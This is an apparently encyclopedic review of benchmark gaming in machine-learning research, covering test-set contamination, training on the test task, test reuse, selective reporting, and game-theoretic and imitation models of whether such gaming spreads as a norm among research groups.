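# Benchmark gaming as a spreading norm in machine-learning research

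## How benchmark scores can be gamed, and what it would mean for gaming to spread

A benchmark in machine learning is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Research groups, meaning teams at companies or universities that build and report on models, use benchmarks to compare their systems. Gaming a benchmark means raising a system's score without a matching gain in the ability the score is meant to measure. The term does not imply intent, since some of the practices can happen by accident. Researchers have known for decades that gaming is possible. The newer worry is that it has become a norm, so that groups do it partly because other groups do, and none could now stop alone without falling behind.

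### From training data to leaderboard

MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits from 1998, has all the parts of a benchmark in simple form. Its most common version, according to the textbook chapter *Datasets*, has 60,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. A developer feeds the training images and their correct labels to a program, which adjusts itself until it labels them well. The developer then runs the resulting model on the test set, the 10,000 images it has not learned from, and counts its mistakes to get a score. Yann LeCun, one of MNIST's creators, kept a leaderboard, a public ranking of systems by score, on his personal website. In February 1999, its error rates ranged from 12 percent for a simple linear method to 0.7 percent for the best neural network.

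Benchmarks for language models look more like school exams. MMLU has 14,042 college-level multiple-choice questions, and GSM8K has math problems that take several steps to solve.

A benchmark score is an estimate of how a model would do on other questions of the same kind. The test questions must be new to the model, because a model that was trained on them can answer from memory. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* describes an experiment with small language models whose training text contained copies of a mathematics test. Their scores on the test rose with the number of copies, but the improvement came from superficial memorization rather than better mathematical ability.

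### Four ways to raise a score

Contamination is the presence of test questions, or close paraphrases of them, in the training data. It can be deliberate, but it can also happen when someone posts a test online and a developer later collects that page along with billions of others. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes a case in which ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, was given one problem from a programming test called HumanEval. The model answered it, then wrote out the next four problems in the test with their reference solutions. It also reproduced the original's misspelling "examble", which programming skill can't explain.

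Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) write in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* that all researchers can agree that "test data should never appear in the training set". Including it on purpose is cheating, and including it by accident is an error that spoils the score. To guard against such accidents, careful developers decontaminate their training data by searching it for test questions and removing them.

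Training on the test task means training on material made to resemble a benchmark, without using its test questions. A developer who knows that MMLU is multiple choice might rewrite ordinary text as questions with four options and train on those. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues say this is "not a malpractice" and start from the premise that it is acceptable or at least unavoidable. Their examples include the makers of Qwen and OLMo 1.7, who mixed instruction-following data into the main body of training text, and the makers of Llama 3, who chose their training mix by checking how trial versions scored on benchmarks.

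Acceptable or not, training on benchmark-style questions raises scores a great deal. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared 56 language models and found that, with the same amount of training computation, those from after November 2023 beat older ones by about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. They then gave every model the same additional practice on similar questions, a procedure called tune-before-test, and the gap between old and new nearly disappeared. Models trained with more computation still scored higher, so the extra practice had not simply erased all differences between models. On two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag, newer models showed an advantage only after the researchers rewrote the questions as multiple choice in the style of MMLU. Much of the newer models' gain therefore seems to be skill at a question format, which is a real skill but not the knowledge that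 people take an MMLU score to measure.

Test-set reuse means choosing among many versions of a system by their scores on the same test set, so that the choice fits chance features of that set. In an artificial example, someone submits 500 sheets of coin-flip answers to a test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions. Each sheet scores close to 50 percent. Without seeing any correct answers, the person can use the reported scores to keep the sheets above 50 percent, roughly half of them, and answer every question by their majority vote. The combined sheet will score about 65 percent on this test and about 50 percent on any other.

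Textbooks have warned against reusing test sets since at least 1973, and a later one recommends keeping the test set in a "vault" until the end of the analysis. Practitioners mostly ignore this advice. *Datasets* notes that popular test sets often go through tens of thousands of evaluations, and hardly anyone calls this cheating. The tolerance is partly excusable because when researchers collected new images for two well-known image benchmarks, accuracy fell, but models that did better on the old test also did better on the new one.

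Selective reporting is publishing only the best of several results, variants or benchmarks. For example, a group might run its model on twelve benchmarks, beat its rivals on seven, and publish only those seven. Few researchers would defend this in principle, but it falls short of fraud because every published number is true. Readers can seldom tell that it has happened, and those who cannot rerun an evaluation have to trust the author's selection. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review of about 100 critical studies, cites an analysis of 24 leading language-model benchmarks. Only four came with scripts for replicating the results, and no more than ten involved repeated runs or a report of statistical significance.

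### How shared benchmarks became the rule

In the early 1960s, several American laboratories were working on machines to read handwriting, and each tested its method on its own samples. *AI as a Sport* (Orr and Kang, 2024) traces the shared benchmark to a dataset made by two researchers at Bell Labs, Highleyman and Kamentsky. They had 50 people write the alphabet and the ten digits, and put the 1,800 characters on punch cards. A method whose inventors had reported 78.4 percent accuracy scored 19.6 percent on these characters. Highleyman offered copies to anyone who would pay for reproduction and shipping, but warned that a proper standard should be more complete. Other laboratories used the data as a standard anyway. One researcher, Bledsoe, trained a program on the characters of 40 writers and tested it on those of the other ten, which is probably the first documented split between training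 and test data.

Shared tests then became an official part of government-funded research. In 1986 Charles Wayne, a program manager at DARPA, the US military's research agency, began to judge speech-recognition projects by their scores on common data prepared by a neutral government institute. Researchers who had objected to a test twice a year were soon testing themselves every hour. Orr and Kang report that some laboratories joined the evaluations without DARPA funding.

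Companies took up the format too. The Netflix Prize ran from 2006 to 2009 and paid a million dollars for better film recommendations. Netflix kept about three million customer ratings secret, ranking entrants on one half of them throughout the contest and choosing the winner on the other half. Entrants knew which customer and film each secret rating belonged to, whereas a held-out benchmark also keeps the test questions from developers. ImageNet, a yearly contest in labeling photographs, ran from 2010 to 2017 and was central to the rise of deep neural networks.

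According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), researchers justify a new method largely by beating the best previous score on a relevant benchmark, and this has become the "iron rule" of machine learning. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) similarly describes benchmarks as the rulers of AI in both senses of the word.

### When the training data came loose

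The change since the ImageNet years that matters most for gaming is that developers now usually choose their own training data. The older benchmarks came with a fixed training set. Everyone in the ImageNet contest could learn from the same labeled photographs, so a difference in score pointed to a difference in method. Language-model benchmarks usually supply only the test questions. Some, such as MMLU, also include practice questions, but no rule limits developers to training on them.

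In the essay *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt points out that when models learn from huge collections of web text, evaluators neither know nor control what the models have already seen. He compares this to an exam for which some students have crammed, so that a better-prepared student may outscore a more capable one.

A fixed training set kept training and test questions apart by design and gave everyone the same preparation, though it didn't stop researchers from reusing the test set or reporting only their best results. Once developers chose their own data, contamination could happen without anyone noticing, and preparing for the test became one of hundreds of design decisions that outsiders couldn't see. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, observe that most language models have no public figures on how much their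 training data overlap with the tests, and that third parties cannot measure the overlap directly because they have no access to the data. This secrecy matters for any claim about norms because a group that wonders whether its rivals are gaming benchmarks usually has to guess.

### Norms, equilibria and tipping points

A norm is a practice that members of a community follow partly because others follow and tolerate it. For example, people queue at a bus stop because others do, and once enough of them push in, the rest do too. Carrying an umbrella in the rain is common but isn't a norm in this sense, since people would do it even if nobody else did.

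A gaming equilibrium is a state in which gaming is common and no single group gains by stopping alone. Suppose ten groups have equally good models and gaming adds five points to anyone's score. If all ten game the benchmark, the leaderboard shows a tie, as it would if none did. But a group that stops alone falls five points behind, and its model looks worse than it is. All ten might prefer a tie without gaming, if only because gaming takes work, but none has an incentive to stop first.

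Widespread gaming can arise from two different incentive structures. In the first, gaming benefits a group whatever the others do, so a clean field would not stay clean for long, because the first group to game would take the lead. In the second, gaming benefits a group only once enough others are doing it. A group that games alone in a mostly clean field stands out, and exposure ruins its reputation, but exposure does little damage once gaming is common because readers already discount everybody's numbers. The second structure has two stable states, a mostly clean field and a mostly gaming one, with a tipping point between them.

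If gaming always benefits researchers, a temporary campaign against it will have no lasting effect, and only a permanent change in the rewards will help. But if the field has two stable states, one where gaming is common and one where it is rare, a strong enough temporary campaign could push the field past the tipping point, after which gaming would stay rare without further effort.

### Three routes to a common practice

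Groups that game benchmarks in the same way may have copied one another or arrived at the practice independently. Orr and Kang describe how the choice of benchmark spreads. A team picks a dataset, perhaps for convenience, and if its model succeeds, later teams are under pressure to use the same one. Techniques for scoring well could spread in a similar way, since Eriksson and colleagues cite a survey that found recipes for high benchmark scores circulating widely online. But the availability of these recipes doesn't show that groups copied one another. Showing that would require evidence that groups took up a practice after contact with a group that had benefited from it.

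Groups may also respond independently to the same rewards. Journals and conferences favor papers that beat the best previous score, and technology executives quote their companies' MMLU results to shareholders. Any competent team under that pressure could work out that practice questions help. From late 2023 onward, developers' technical reports began to mention the practices that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues collected. That timing fits equally well whether groups were imitating each other or had all started to chase the same few benchmarks in the same year.

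Groups can also inherit the practice through shared datasets and tools, without deciding to adopt it. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base is a public base model, which other researchers can download and develop for their own purposes. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* found that the model could reproduce 96 percent of the HumanEval problems along with their solutions. Anyone who builds on it and then reports a HumanEval score starts with an inflated number, however careful their own work is. Contamination can become widespread this way without researchers imitating each other or sharing a norm.

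Each route needs a different remedy. Sanctions against prominent offenders might discourage others from copying them. Sanctions would do less where researchers are responding to a common reward, because the reward itself has to change. They would do nothing about a contaminated dataset that people keep downloading without knowing it is contaminated.

### Signs of a gaming equilibrium

Five observable signs would support the view that the field has settled into gaming, and each has an innocent look-alike.

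1. Gaming is common. It turns up in many groups, at companies and universities alike, and not just in a few notorious cases. Widespread accidents can look the same.
2. It pays, given what others do. A group that stopped alone would lose rank and, with it, publications, customers or investment. An inflated score is not enough if nobody acts on it.
3. It passes from group to group. Adoption follows contact with an earlier adopter more closely than it follows the calendar; otherwise a shared reward explains it as well.
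4. It survives exposure. After outsiders catch one group, that group and its rivals carry on much as before. A pause, or a switch to a subtler method, is easy to mistake for reform.
5. A large enough push reverses it, and the field stays clean after the push has ended. If gaming returns as soon as the auditors leave, they were only suppressing it.

These signs support different claims. If gaming is common and benefits each group given what the others do, the field is in an equilibrium, even if every group started gaming independently. Evidence that gaming spread from one group to another would show imitation. Only a reversal that lasts after its cause is gone would show that the field has two stable states. A failed attempt at reversal proves little, because the attempt may not have reached the tipping point.

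## Game models of competing developers

Game theory makes precise the idea that no group gains by giving up benchmark gaming alone. A game model specifies the players, the choices open to each, and what each player gets from every combination of choices. In a Nash equilibrium, no player could do better by changing only their own choice. Four recent models apply this approach to AI developers or to entrants in machine-learning contests. They differ on whether gaming by some groups makes it more attractive to the rest, which determines whether gaming can spread.

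### Contamination as a choice

Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025), in *GAPERON*, a report on a family of French and English language models, include a short game about contamination. Each developer chooses a contamination level c between 0 and 1, meaning the extent to which benchmark data enter its training. The choice need not be deliberate, since a developer who never searches the data accepts whatever the web contains. The developer's payoff is

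m(c − c̄) − αc − βp(c) − γ,

where the last cost, γ, applies only if c is above zero.

The term m(c − c̄) is the leaderboard gain, where c is the developer's contamination, c̄ is the average among the other developers, and m is the value of each unit of the difference. The term αc is the harm to the model's general quality, and γ is a fixed loss from contaminating at all. The probability of detection, p(c), rises from 0 for a clean model to 1 for a model trained only on benchmark data. The penalty on detection is β.

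A developer cannot change c̄, so mc̄ does not affect its decision. It gains (m − α) per unit of contamination and weighs this against the risk of detection and the fixed cost. If m is no larger than α, the best choice is zero. If m is larger, the developer considers the level c* at which the added risk equals the added gain, βp′(c*) = m − α. It chooses c* if the gain net of detection risk, (m − α)c* − βp(c*), covers the fixed cost γ, and zero otherwise. Every developer makes the same calculation, so either all of them choose c* or all of them choose zero.

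With m = 10, α = 2, β = 10 and a detection probability of c², the best positive level of contamination is 0.4, which gains a developer 1.6 before the fixed cost. If the fixed cost is 2, no developer contaminates, but if it is 1, all do, and each is 0.6 better off than if it alone had abstained. Since all contaminate equally, none gets ahead on the leaderboard, and each bears costs of 3.4 that it would avoid if nobody contaminated. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each developer gains by contaminating even though all would prefer that none did.

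The advantage of 0.6 is the same whether the other developers are clean or contaminated, so each set of parameters has a single equilibrium, apart from exact ties. A temporary campaign against contamination would therefore have no lasting effect in this model.

A small change to the model does create a tipping point. Suppose the penalty for detection is 20 in a clean field but only 10 in a field where everyone contaminates at 0.4, because readers have stopped being shocked. The most a developer could gain by contaminating is then 0.8 in the clean field, which is less than the fixed cost of 1, and 1.6 in the contaminated field, which is more. The clean field would therefore stay clean and the contaminated field would stay contaminated. The equations can't establish whether real penalties shrink in this way, which depends on how the field treats offenders.

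Godey and colleagues think contamination is the more likely equilibrium in the real field. In their view, developers get more credit for an edge on well-known benchmarks than for text that reads well, and no method can identify a mildly contaminated model with high confidence. For the same reasons, they did not clean their own training data. But their view is an informed opinion about m, α and p, none of which they estimated. They also concede that the gain from contamination is not actually linear at high levels.

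### A race with no resting point

*Leaderboard Incentives* (Chen, Zhang and Hardt, 2026) describes a game in which developers can train on the test task. Most researchers tolerate this practice, so the game has no detection or penalty. The benchmark's designer first announces how much tuning, if any, every model will get before scoring. On an ordinary leaderboard, the amount is zero. The developers then simultaneously choose how much benchmark-specific training to add. Each developer's model has a fixed underlying ability that the other developers know but the designer does not. A developer's payoff is the reward for its final rank minus the cost of the added training.

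Suppose group A's model scores 80 without gaming and group B's scores 78. First place is worth 10, second place is worth nothing, and each added point costs 1. Ties go to A. The two groups then have reason to go around in a circle:

1. Neither group games, and A collects the prize. B notices that slightly more than 2 extra points would win first place and leave a profit of almost 8.
2. B overtakes. A can retake the lead for a fraction of a point, B can answer, and the scores climb.
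3. A deters B. Since the prize is 10, B will never pay for more than 10 extra points, which would bring it to 88. If A adds 8 points and reaches 88 itself, B has no profitable reply and drops back to 78.
4. A relaxes. It is paying for 8 points to beat a rival that has given up, so it returns to 80, and B can overtake again.

No pair of fixed effort levels is stable. The losing developer always saves money by cutting its effort to zero. The winner can then cut its own effort to the minimum that keeps it in first place, which lets the loser overtake it at little expense.

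Chen and colleagues prove a general version for any number of developers. In any pure-strategy equilibrium, where each developer chooses one definite amount of effort, nobody games and the ranking follows true ability. Such an equilibrium exists only if, for every two neighbors on the leaderboard, the effort the lower one needs to overtake the other is at least as great as the reward it would gain. In the example, overtaking takes effort equivalent to 2 units of reward. With a prize of 1.5, B would leave its score at 78, and the leaderboard would be free of gaming and correctly ranked.

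So the danger lies in large gaps between the rewards for adjacent ranks. Suppose ten groups have scores two points apart. If the reward falls by 1 with each rank, no group has a reason to climb, because moving up a rank means giving up 2 to gain 1. If the whole reward goes to first place, the race starts at the top. If the top five share it equally, the race starts between fifth and sixth. Tightly bunched scores have the same effect as large rewards, because a small gain is enough to overtake a rival. Scores bunch on old tests that every leading model nearly completes and on new ones that are too hard for all of them.

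Chen and colleagues state without qualification in their abstract that current benchmarks have no Nash equilibrium. In their theorem, however, this depends on the reward gaps, and they do not measure the rewards on any actual leaderboard. Their result also concerns only pure-strategy equilibria.

### What random effort changes

In a mixed strategy, a player chooses among several actions with fixed probabilities. Few companies choose at random how hard to train for a test, but the probabilities can also represent rivals' uncertainty about what a company will do. The example has an equilibrium only if the model allows mixed strategies.

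The example is an all-pay auction, in which everyone pays their bid but only the highest bidder wins, and group A has a head start of 2 points. *Colonel Blotto Games with Favoritism* (Vu and Loiseau, 2021) characterizes the equilibria of two-player auctions of this kind. With the numbers above, each group does nothing 20 percent of the time. Otherwise, A adds between 0 and 8 points and B adds between 2 and 10, with every amount in each range equally likely. Each group then does equally well with any amount it might choose, so neither can improve by changing its plan.

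On average A adds 3.2 points and B adds 4.8, so together they spend 8 of the 10 that first place is worth. The weaker model wins 48 percent of the time. A's expected profit is 2, down from 10 without gaming, and B's is zero. This fits the definition of a gaming equilibrium because both groups game most of the time, neither gains by stopping alone, and the ranking is hardly better than a coin toss. Chen and colleagues' theorem therefore rules out a settled amount of gaming but allows an equilibrium in which gaming is common and its amount keeps changing.

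With more players, most have no reason to game. In *All-Pay Contests*, Siegel (2009) derived a formula for equilibrium payoffs when many players compete for several identical prizes. In the ordinary case, only as many players as there are prizes expect a profit. Suppose a group C, whose model scores 76, joins the example. To be sure of winning, C would need to reach 88, at a cost of 12 for a prize of 10, and every smaller bid also loses money on average, so C does not game at all. On a winner-take-all leaderboard with clear differences in ability, the top two groups would therefore game hard and the rest would report honest scores.

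### Tuning every model before the test

The designer of a leaderboard cannot set the rewards, which come from customers, investors and journals, but can change how much effort a developer needs to overtake a rival. Tune-before-test raises that effort by having the evaluator tune each model for the benchmark before testing it. Because practice for a benchmark has diminishing returns, a developer who adds more gains little.

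Chen and colleagues prove that the effort needed to overtake a neighbor never falls as the evaluator's tuning increases. Once there is enough tuning that overtaking never gains a developer more than the effort it takes, it is an equilibrium for developers to make no extra effort, and the ranking follows ability. Further tuning cannot undo this. The designer does not need to know which model is better.

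For tune-before-test to work, however, the evaluator's tuning must raise the effort needed to overtake a stronger model, so showing that this effort never falls is not enough. In the worked example, each point takes the same effort. If tuning lifts A to 85 and B to 83, B can still take first place with slightly more than 2 units of effort, the same as before tuning. The method works only if matching a stronger model gets harder and harder for a weaker one as both approach their limits.

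To test this, Chen and colleagues trained five Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on practice questions for Winogrande, a test of what a pronoun refers to. They used model size as a stand-in for ability. Each training step used eight examples, and they fitted a curve to each model's accuracy over the first 3,000 steps. With no tuning by the evaluator, 18 extra steps were enough to change a rank. With 3,000 steps of tuning by the evaluator, they estimated from the fitted curves that changing a rank would take at least 384,668 extra steps.

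That number is more than a hundred times larger than any amount of training Chen and colleagues observed. It is good evidence that overtaking becomes far harder, but the exact step count is unreliable. The comparison is also easy, because neighboring sizes in one family differ a good deal in ability. Rival companies' best models may be nearly equal, and by Chen and colleagues' formula, models that learn at similar rates need more tuning to keep them in order.

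Their game model also assumes that a model's ability limits the score it can reach through practice. A model trained on the test questions themselves can exceed that limit by memorizing answers. Giving every model the same practice would not remove this advantage, so tune-before-test corrects for training on the test task but not for contamination, which requires other methods. Tune-before-test also requires the evaluator to use more computing power, and its scores partly measure how well a model adapts to new training.

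### When groups can also improve their models

Chen and colleagues hold each model's ability fixed, so developers in their game can put effort only into gaming the benchmark. Real developers also choose how much to invest in better methods. *Performance Manipulation* (Qiu, Yu and Xu, 2026) gives contestants both options. Creative effort, such as designing a new algorithm, pays off more for contestants with more expertise. Mechanistic effort, such as trying thousands of settings by brute force, works equally well for everyone and becomes more productive as AI tools improve. The paper is mainly about hiring, but its first example and its data come from machine-learning contests.

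In this model, each contestant knows their own ability but only the distribution of the others' abilities, and scores depend partly on luck. These two changes restore a pure-strategy equilibrium, in which abler contestants aim for scores at least as high as those of weaker ones. Luck helps because a small lead no longer guarantees the prize. Suppose that in the earlier example, luck gives B a 42 percent chance of first place, and 2 extra points would raise it to 50 percent. B would still have to give up 2 to gain those points, but they now add only 0.8 to B's expected prize, so B does not pursue them.

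Qiu and colleagues compare the contest with a world in which contestants are rewarded for their score but not for their rank. They define manipulation as responding to competition by doing more mechanistic work without doing more creative work. Low-ability contestants manipulate in this sense, while more capable ones who mix the two kinds of work do more of both. If AI tools become powerful enough, everyone does only mechanistic work, and scores no longer indicate ability.

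In the model, steeper prizes also reduce manipulation, which seems to contradict Chen and colleagues' result that large reward gaps start a race. The results differ partly because a bigger prize can draw out real innovation when innovation is an option, but not when ability is fixed. They also differ because of how manipulators are defined. A contestant who responds to a bigger prize with a little creative work and a lot more mechanistic work no longer counts as a manipulator. The number of manipulators can therefore fall while total mechanistic effort rises, and the total matters more to someone reading a leaderboard.

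Qiu and colleagues checked the model against 28 contests held between 2010 and 2021 on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions. They used a language model to count the creative and mechanistic techniques in each of about 1,500 scripts that contestants had made public. Contestants with Kaggle's expert rank used roughly 50 percent more creative techniques than the others, and about the same number of mechanistic ones. This supports the distinction between the two kinds of effort, but it does not show that competition causes manipulation, because the data include no comparable work done outside a contest. Only about 3 percent of entries came with public code, and contestants who publish their code may manipulate less than those who don't.

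Mechanistic effort also covers more than gaming, since a thorough search for good settings can produce a better model. Kaggle ranks final entries on test answers it withheld during the contest, so a method that fits only the visible scores will fail in the final ranking.

### One developer facing one evaluator

*Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models a game between one evaluator and one developer, with no competition between developers. The evaluator wants a model that is good at everything society needs, but has tests for only some of the relevant tasks. The developer wants a high score. If the evaluator publishes a fixed list of tasks it will test, the developer trains for those and has no incentive to work on anything else. Truong and colleagues prove that no published fixed list can guarantee the best outcome for society when relevant tasks are missing from it.

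Their remedy is to keep the tests secret and draw them at random. Suppose the evaluator has tests in mathematics and programming, while the developer also has private tests in Swahili. A developer who thinks Swahili might come up will train for it, even though the evaluator has no such test. The benefit depends on the developer's beliefs, so a developer who correctly guesses that the pool contains only mathematics and programming will train as narrowly as before.

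Secrecy also becomes less effective over time, because the developer learns something about what the evaluator asks in each round of testing. In one version of the model, an upper bound on the resulting loss grows in proportion to s/(s + N), where s is the number of tasks the developer has seen and N is the number of tasks in the world. With 400 tasks and 10 revealed per round, the bound reaches half its maximum after 40 rounds. Using fewer tasks per round slows this growth but makes the scores noisier. The lasting solution is for the evaluator to keep finding and filling the gaps in its tests. In simulations of 200 rounds with questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the harm grew steadily without such corrections but peaked and then shrank with them. Corrections are slow in practice. Truong and colleagues note that the benchmark suite HELM added only about 20 benchmarks in five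 years.

A developer with no rivals would still specialize in the published tests, as long as someone rewarded the score. So even if many groups do this at once, the practice may not be a norm.

### Assumptions that could change the answer

Chen and colleagues rank developers' models by a single ability. They cite evidence that one general factor accounts for much of the variation in scores across benchmarks. Their setup also allows several abilities if each benchmark gives them fixed weights. With several abilities, though, the right ranking differs between benchmarks, and a group can look for the benchmark that favors its model. None of the four game models includes this kind of selective reporting.

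Many leaderboards combine several tests, which also changes how hard they are to game. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) treats such a suite as an election in which the datasets are voters and the models are candidates. It shows how to compute exactly how many of the datasets a developer would have to train on to put a given model first. The calculation holds the rival models fixed, so it covers only a single win and leaves out how the losing developers would respond.

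The race between A and B depends heavily on the assumption that developers know one another's abilities. Group A can deter B at 88 only because A knows where B's limit is. Real groups rarely have this information before a rival's release. In Qiu and colleagues' model, private knowledge and luck in the scoring were enough to restore a pure equilibrium, so the endless race may result partly from assuming full information. Chen and colleagues list noisy scores and uncertainty about competitors among the extensions still to be made.

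In all the models with rivals, the groups compete once. In reality, they compete on the same leaderboards every few months, and repeated competition can support restraint. In the contamination game with a fixed penalty of 1, suppose all the developers stay clean on the understanding that one breach will end the truce for good. A developer who breaks it gains 0.6 in that round and loses 3.4 in every later one, so anyone who cares moderately about the future would keep to it. A field where everyone stays clean and one where everyone contaminates would then both be stable, even with a constant penalty for detection. But the truce works only if developers can tell when someone has broken it, and most of them keep their training data secret.

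Reputation is the least developed part of all four models. Godey and colleagues include a penalty for detection that is the same for everyone at all times. A famous company presumably has more to lose than an unknown one, and a scandal might do more damage in a field that has seen few of them. In the other three models, a group loses nothing if outsiders find out how it got its score.

### Predictions for a field of many groups

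The models make different predictions about which groups in a field of fifty would game benchmarks. In the contamination game, all fifty contaminate to the same degree, which inflates every score but leaves the ranking unchanged. If some groups fear exposure less than others, they contaminate more and rise in the ranking. In the race for rank, only groups close to a step where a small rise brings a large reward engage in gaming. In Qiu and colleagues' model, the weakest contestants come closest to pure manipulation because they gain little from creative work. If Truong and colleagues' reasoning extends to many developers, each would train narrowly for the public tests, regardless of rank.

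The models also differ in how a group should respond when its rivals game more. In the contamination game, it should not change how much it games. In the race between A and B, it should game more too, until quitting becomes the better choice. If A adds 3 points, B's best reply is to add slightly more than 5, but if A adds 8, B should quit. A tipping point would require gaming to become steadily more attractive as more groups take it up, which happens in neither model.

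The groups in these models also don't learn from one another. Each already knows every way to game a benchmark and immediately works out its best choice. If gaming became more common over several years, the models could explain it only by a change in incentives, such as larger rewards for rank, cheaper practice data or weaker detection. Explaining how a technique spread from group to group while incentives stayed the same would require a different kind of model, in which groups watch what succeeds and copy it.

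## Models of imitation and tipping points

In imitation models, research groups copy the methods of others who have done well, rather than calculating their own best choice as the developers do in Godey and colleagues' contamination game. A successful method therefore becomes more common whether or not anyone understands why it works. The most relevant of these models describes published experiments in fields such as psychology, but most of its parts have counterparts in benchmarking.

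### Labs that inherit their methods

In *The natural selection of bad science*, Smaldino and McElreath (2016) report that across 44 reviews of behavioral science work published between 1960 and 2011, the average chance of detecting a small effect was 24 percent. It did not improve over time, even though critics had warned since 1962 that studies were too weak to detect small effects. Smaldino and McElreath argue that weak methods persist because they produce more papers, and researchers with more papers train more of the next generation.

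Their model has 100 labs that test hypotheses, of which one in ten is true. Each lab has three traits:

- Power, W, is the probability that the lab recognizes a true hypothesis. It starts at 0.8.
- Effort, e, is the care the lab takes to avoid confirming false hypotheses. It ranges from 1 to 100 and starts at 75.
- The replication rate is the share of the lab's studies that repeat published work.

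A lab confirms a false hypothesis with probability W/(1 + (1 − W)e), which is 5 percent at the starting values and 67 percent at minimum effort. But effort takes time, so in each time step a lab begins a study with probability 1 − 0.2 log₁₀ e, which is about 0.63 at effort 75 and 1 at effort 1.

In each step, the labs first do research. Journals accept every new positive result and no new negative ones, and each accepted paper earns its lab one point. The program then picks ten labs at random and closes the oldest. It picks another ten, and the one with the most points founds a replacement lab. The new lab inherits its founder's traits, occasionally with a small random change. This represents students of successful professors starting their own labs, or researchers copying a prestigious lab.

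When Smaldino and McElreath held power fixed and let effort change, effort fell and false findings multiplied. Under their formulas, a lab at effort 75 publishes about 0.08 papers per step, 36 percent of them false, while a lab at effort 1 publishes 0.68, 88 percent of them false. No lab in the model cheats or chooses its effort. Effort falls because careless labs publish more and so leave more descendants.

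This version has no tipping point, because low effort produces more papers no matter what other labs do. In benchmarking, a leading score would replace a paper, and effort would mean keeping test questions out of the training data and comparing models fairly. Inheritance could happen when researchers change employers or when labs reuse datasets and training recipes.

### Why replication did not stop the decline

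Smaldino and McElreath then let labs check one another's findings. A lab earned half a point for each replication it ran, whatever the outcome. The lab whose finding was tested gained 0.1 points if it held up and lost 100, the value of a hundred papers, if it failed. Effort still collapsed, and when half of all studies were replications, it fell more slowly but to the same level.

In a simplified version of their model without inheritance, Smaldino and McElreath found that enough replication could make careful labs score higher on average than careless ones. But some careless labs escaped detection by luck and had the highest scores. In the full model, new labs descend from the top scorers, so careless methods can still spread.

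The same could happen with benchmarks. Suppose gaming gains a group 1 point, but outsiders expose one gaming group in ten, which then loses 25 points. On average, gaming groups end up 1.5 points behind clean ones. But nine out of ten are 1 point ahead, so anyone who copies the current leader will almost certainly copy a group that games. Rare but severe punishment is therefore a weak deterrent when groups imitate winners.

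Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the original model from its written description and found a programming error, which they report in *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*. In the original code, changes in a lab's replication rate had no effect on what the lab studied. In the corrected version, labs first turned to replication because journals always accepted it, and after about 730,000 steps nearly all studies were replications. But labs put less and less effort into them. Eventually careless new findings became more rewarding, and replication declined again. The false-positive rate still ended at 67 percent, so the main conclusion stands.

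### When careful work can survive

Researchers have since adapted the framework to other questions. *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science* (2019), for example, examines how willing labs are to take risks. The most important reply to the original result is Stewart and Plotkin's *The natural selection of good science* (2020). In their model, effort also helps a lab choose better hypotheses. In one set of simulations, a hypothesis had a 1 percent chance of being true at minimum effort and up to 25 percent at high effort. The model then had two stable states, one careful and one careless. A careful lab that relaxes slightly picks worse hypotheses but still tests them strictly enough to reject most of them, so it publishes less.

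Honest evaluation might benefit a research group in a similar way in benchmarking, since a group with clean internal tests can tell which changes really improve its models. But the protection in Stewart and Plotkin's model works only against small reductions in effort. By their formulas, a lab that dropped straight to minimum effort would declare every hypothesis true and publish more than any careful lab. A research group can make that kind of jump by adding test questions to its training data. Without replication, a lab's output in this model depends only on its own effort, so the two stable states don't come from labs changing one another's incentives, as they would with a norm.

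Stewart and Plotkin also found that replication at a rate fixed by policy could greatly widen the range of starting points that led to careful science. When labs could choose their own rate and failed replications were very damaging, replication nearly disappeared. The careless state remained stable as long as new findings were rewarded at least as much as replications.

*Randomly auditing research labs could be an affordable way to improve research* (Barnett, Zardo and Graves, 2018) added audits to Smaldino and McElreath's model. Auditors knew each lab's true error rate and closed the lab if it was among the worst third. Audited labs that stayed open increased their effort, as did their parent and child labs. When 1.35 percent of papers were audited, 71 percent of runs avoided a collapse, compared with 0.2 percent without audits.

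The same audits never prevented a collapse when labs started at effort 50 rather than 75, although the lower starting effort raises the initial false-positive rate only from 5 to 7 percent. A likely reason is that cutting effort increases output more when effort is already low. By the model's formulas, reducing effort by one point adds about 0.6 percent to a lab's output at effort 75, 1.1 percent at effort 50 and 7 percent at effort 10. The audits' success also depended on the assumption that labs respond by taking more care. Audits prevented a collapse in only 0.4 percent of runs without that response. When labs did respond, audits worked better if auditors closed no labs.

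Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens (2019), in *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection of bad science*, used a model to compare reforms of publishing and funding. Very good but imperfect peer review reduced the share of published findings that were false, but did not reduce the labs' own error rates. Reserving grants for the most rigorous labs reduced both if each grant was small. A funding lottery open to all labs with false-positive rates below 30 percent often cut the share of false findings by about 60 percent. By analogy, better filtering of benchmark scores could make a leaderboard more accurate without changing developers' habits.

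### A worked example of a tipping point

The following example is an illustration with invented numbers. Let x be the share of groups that game benchmarks and b the gain from gaming. The sanction is s(1 − x), where s is what a lone offender would suffer. It shrinks as gaming becomes common and vanishes when everyone does it. The net payoff from gaming is then

b − s(1 − x).

Suppose that groups now and then compare themselves with others and switch to whichever practice earns more on average. A standard equation for this kind of imitation is

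dx/dt = x(1 − x)[b − s(1 − x)].

The factor x(1 − x) reflects the fact that a group can switch only if it meets one that does the opposite. The bracket is the net payoff, and its sign determines whether gaming spreads or declines. It is zero where b = s(1 − x), which gives the tipping point

x* = 1 − b/s.

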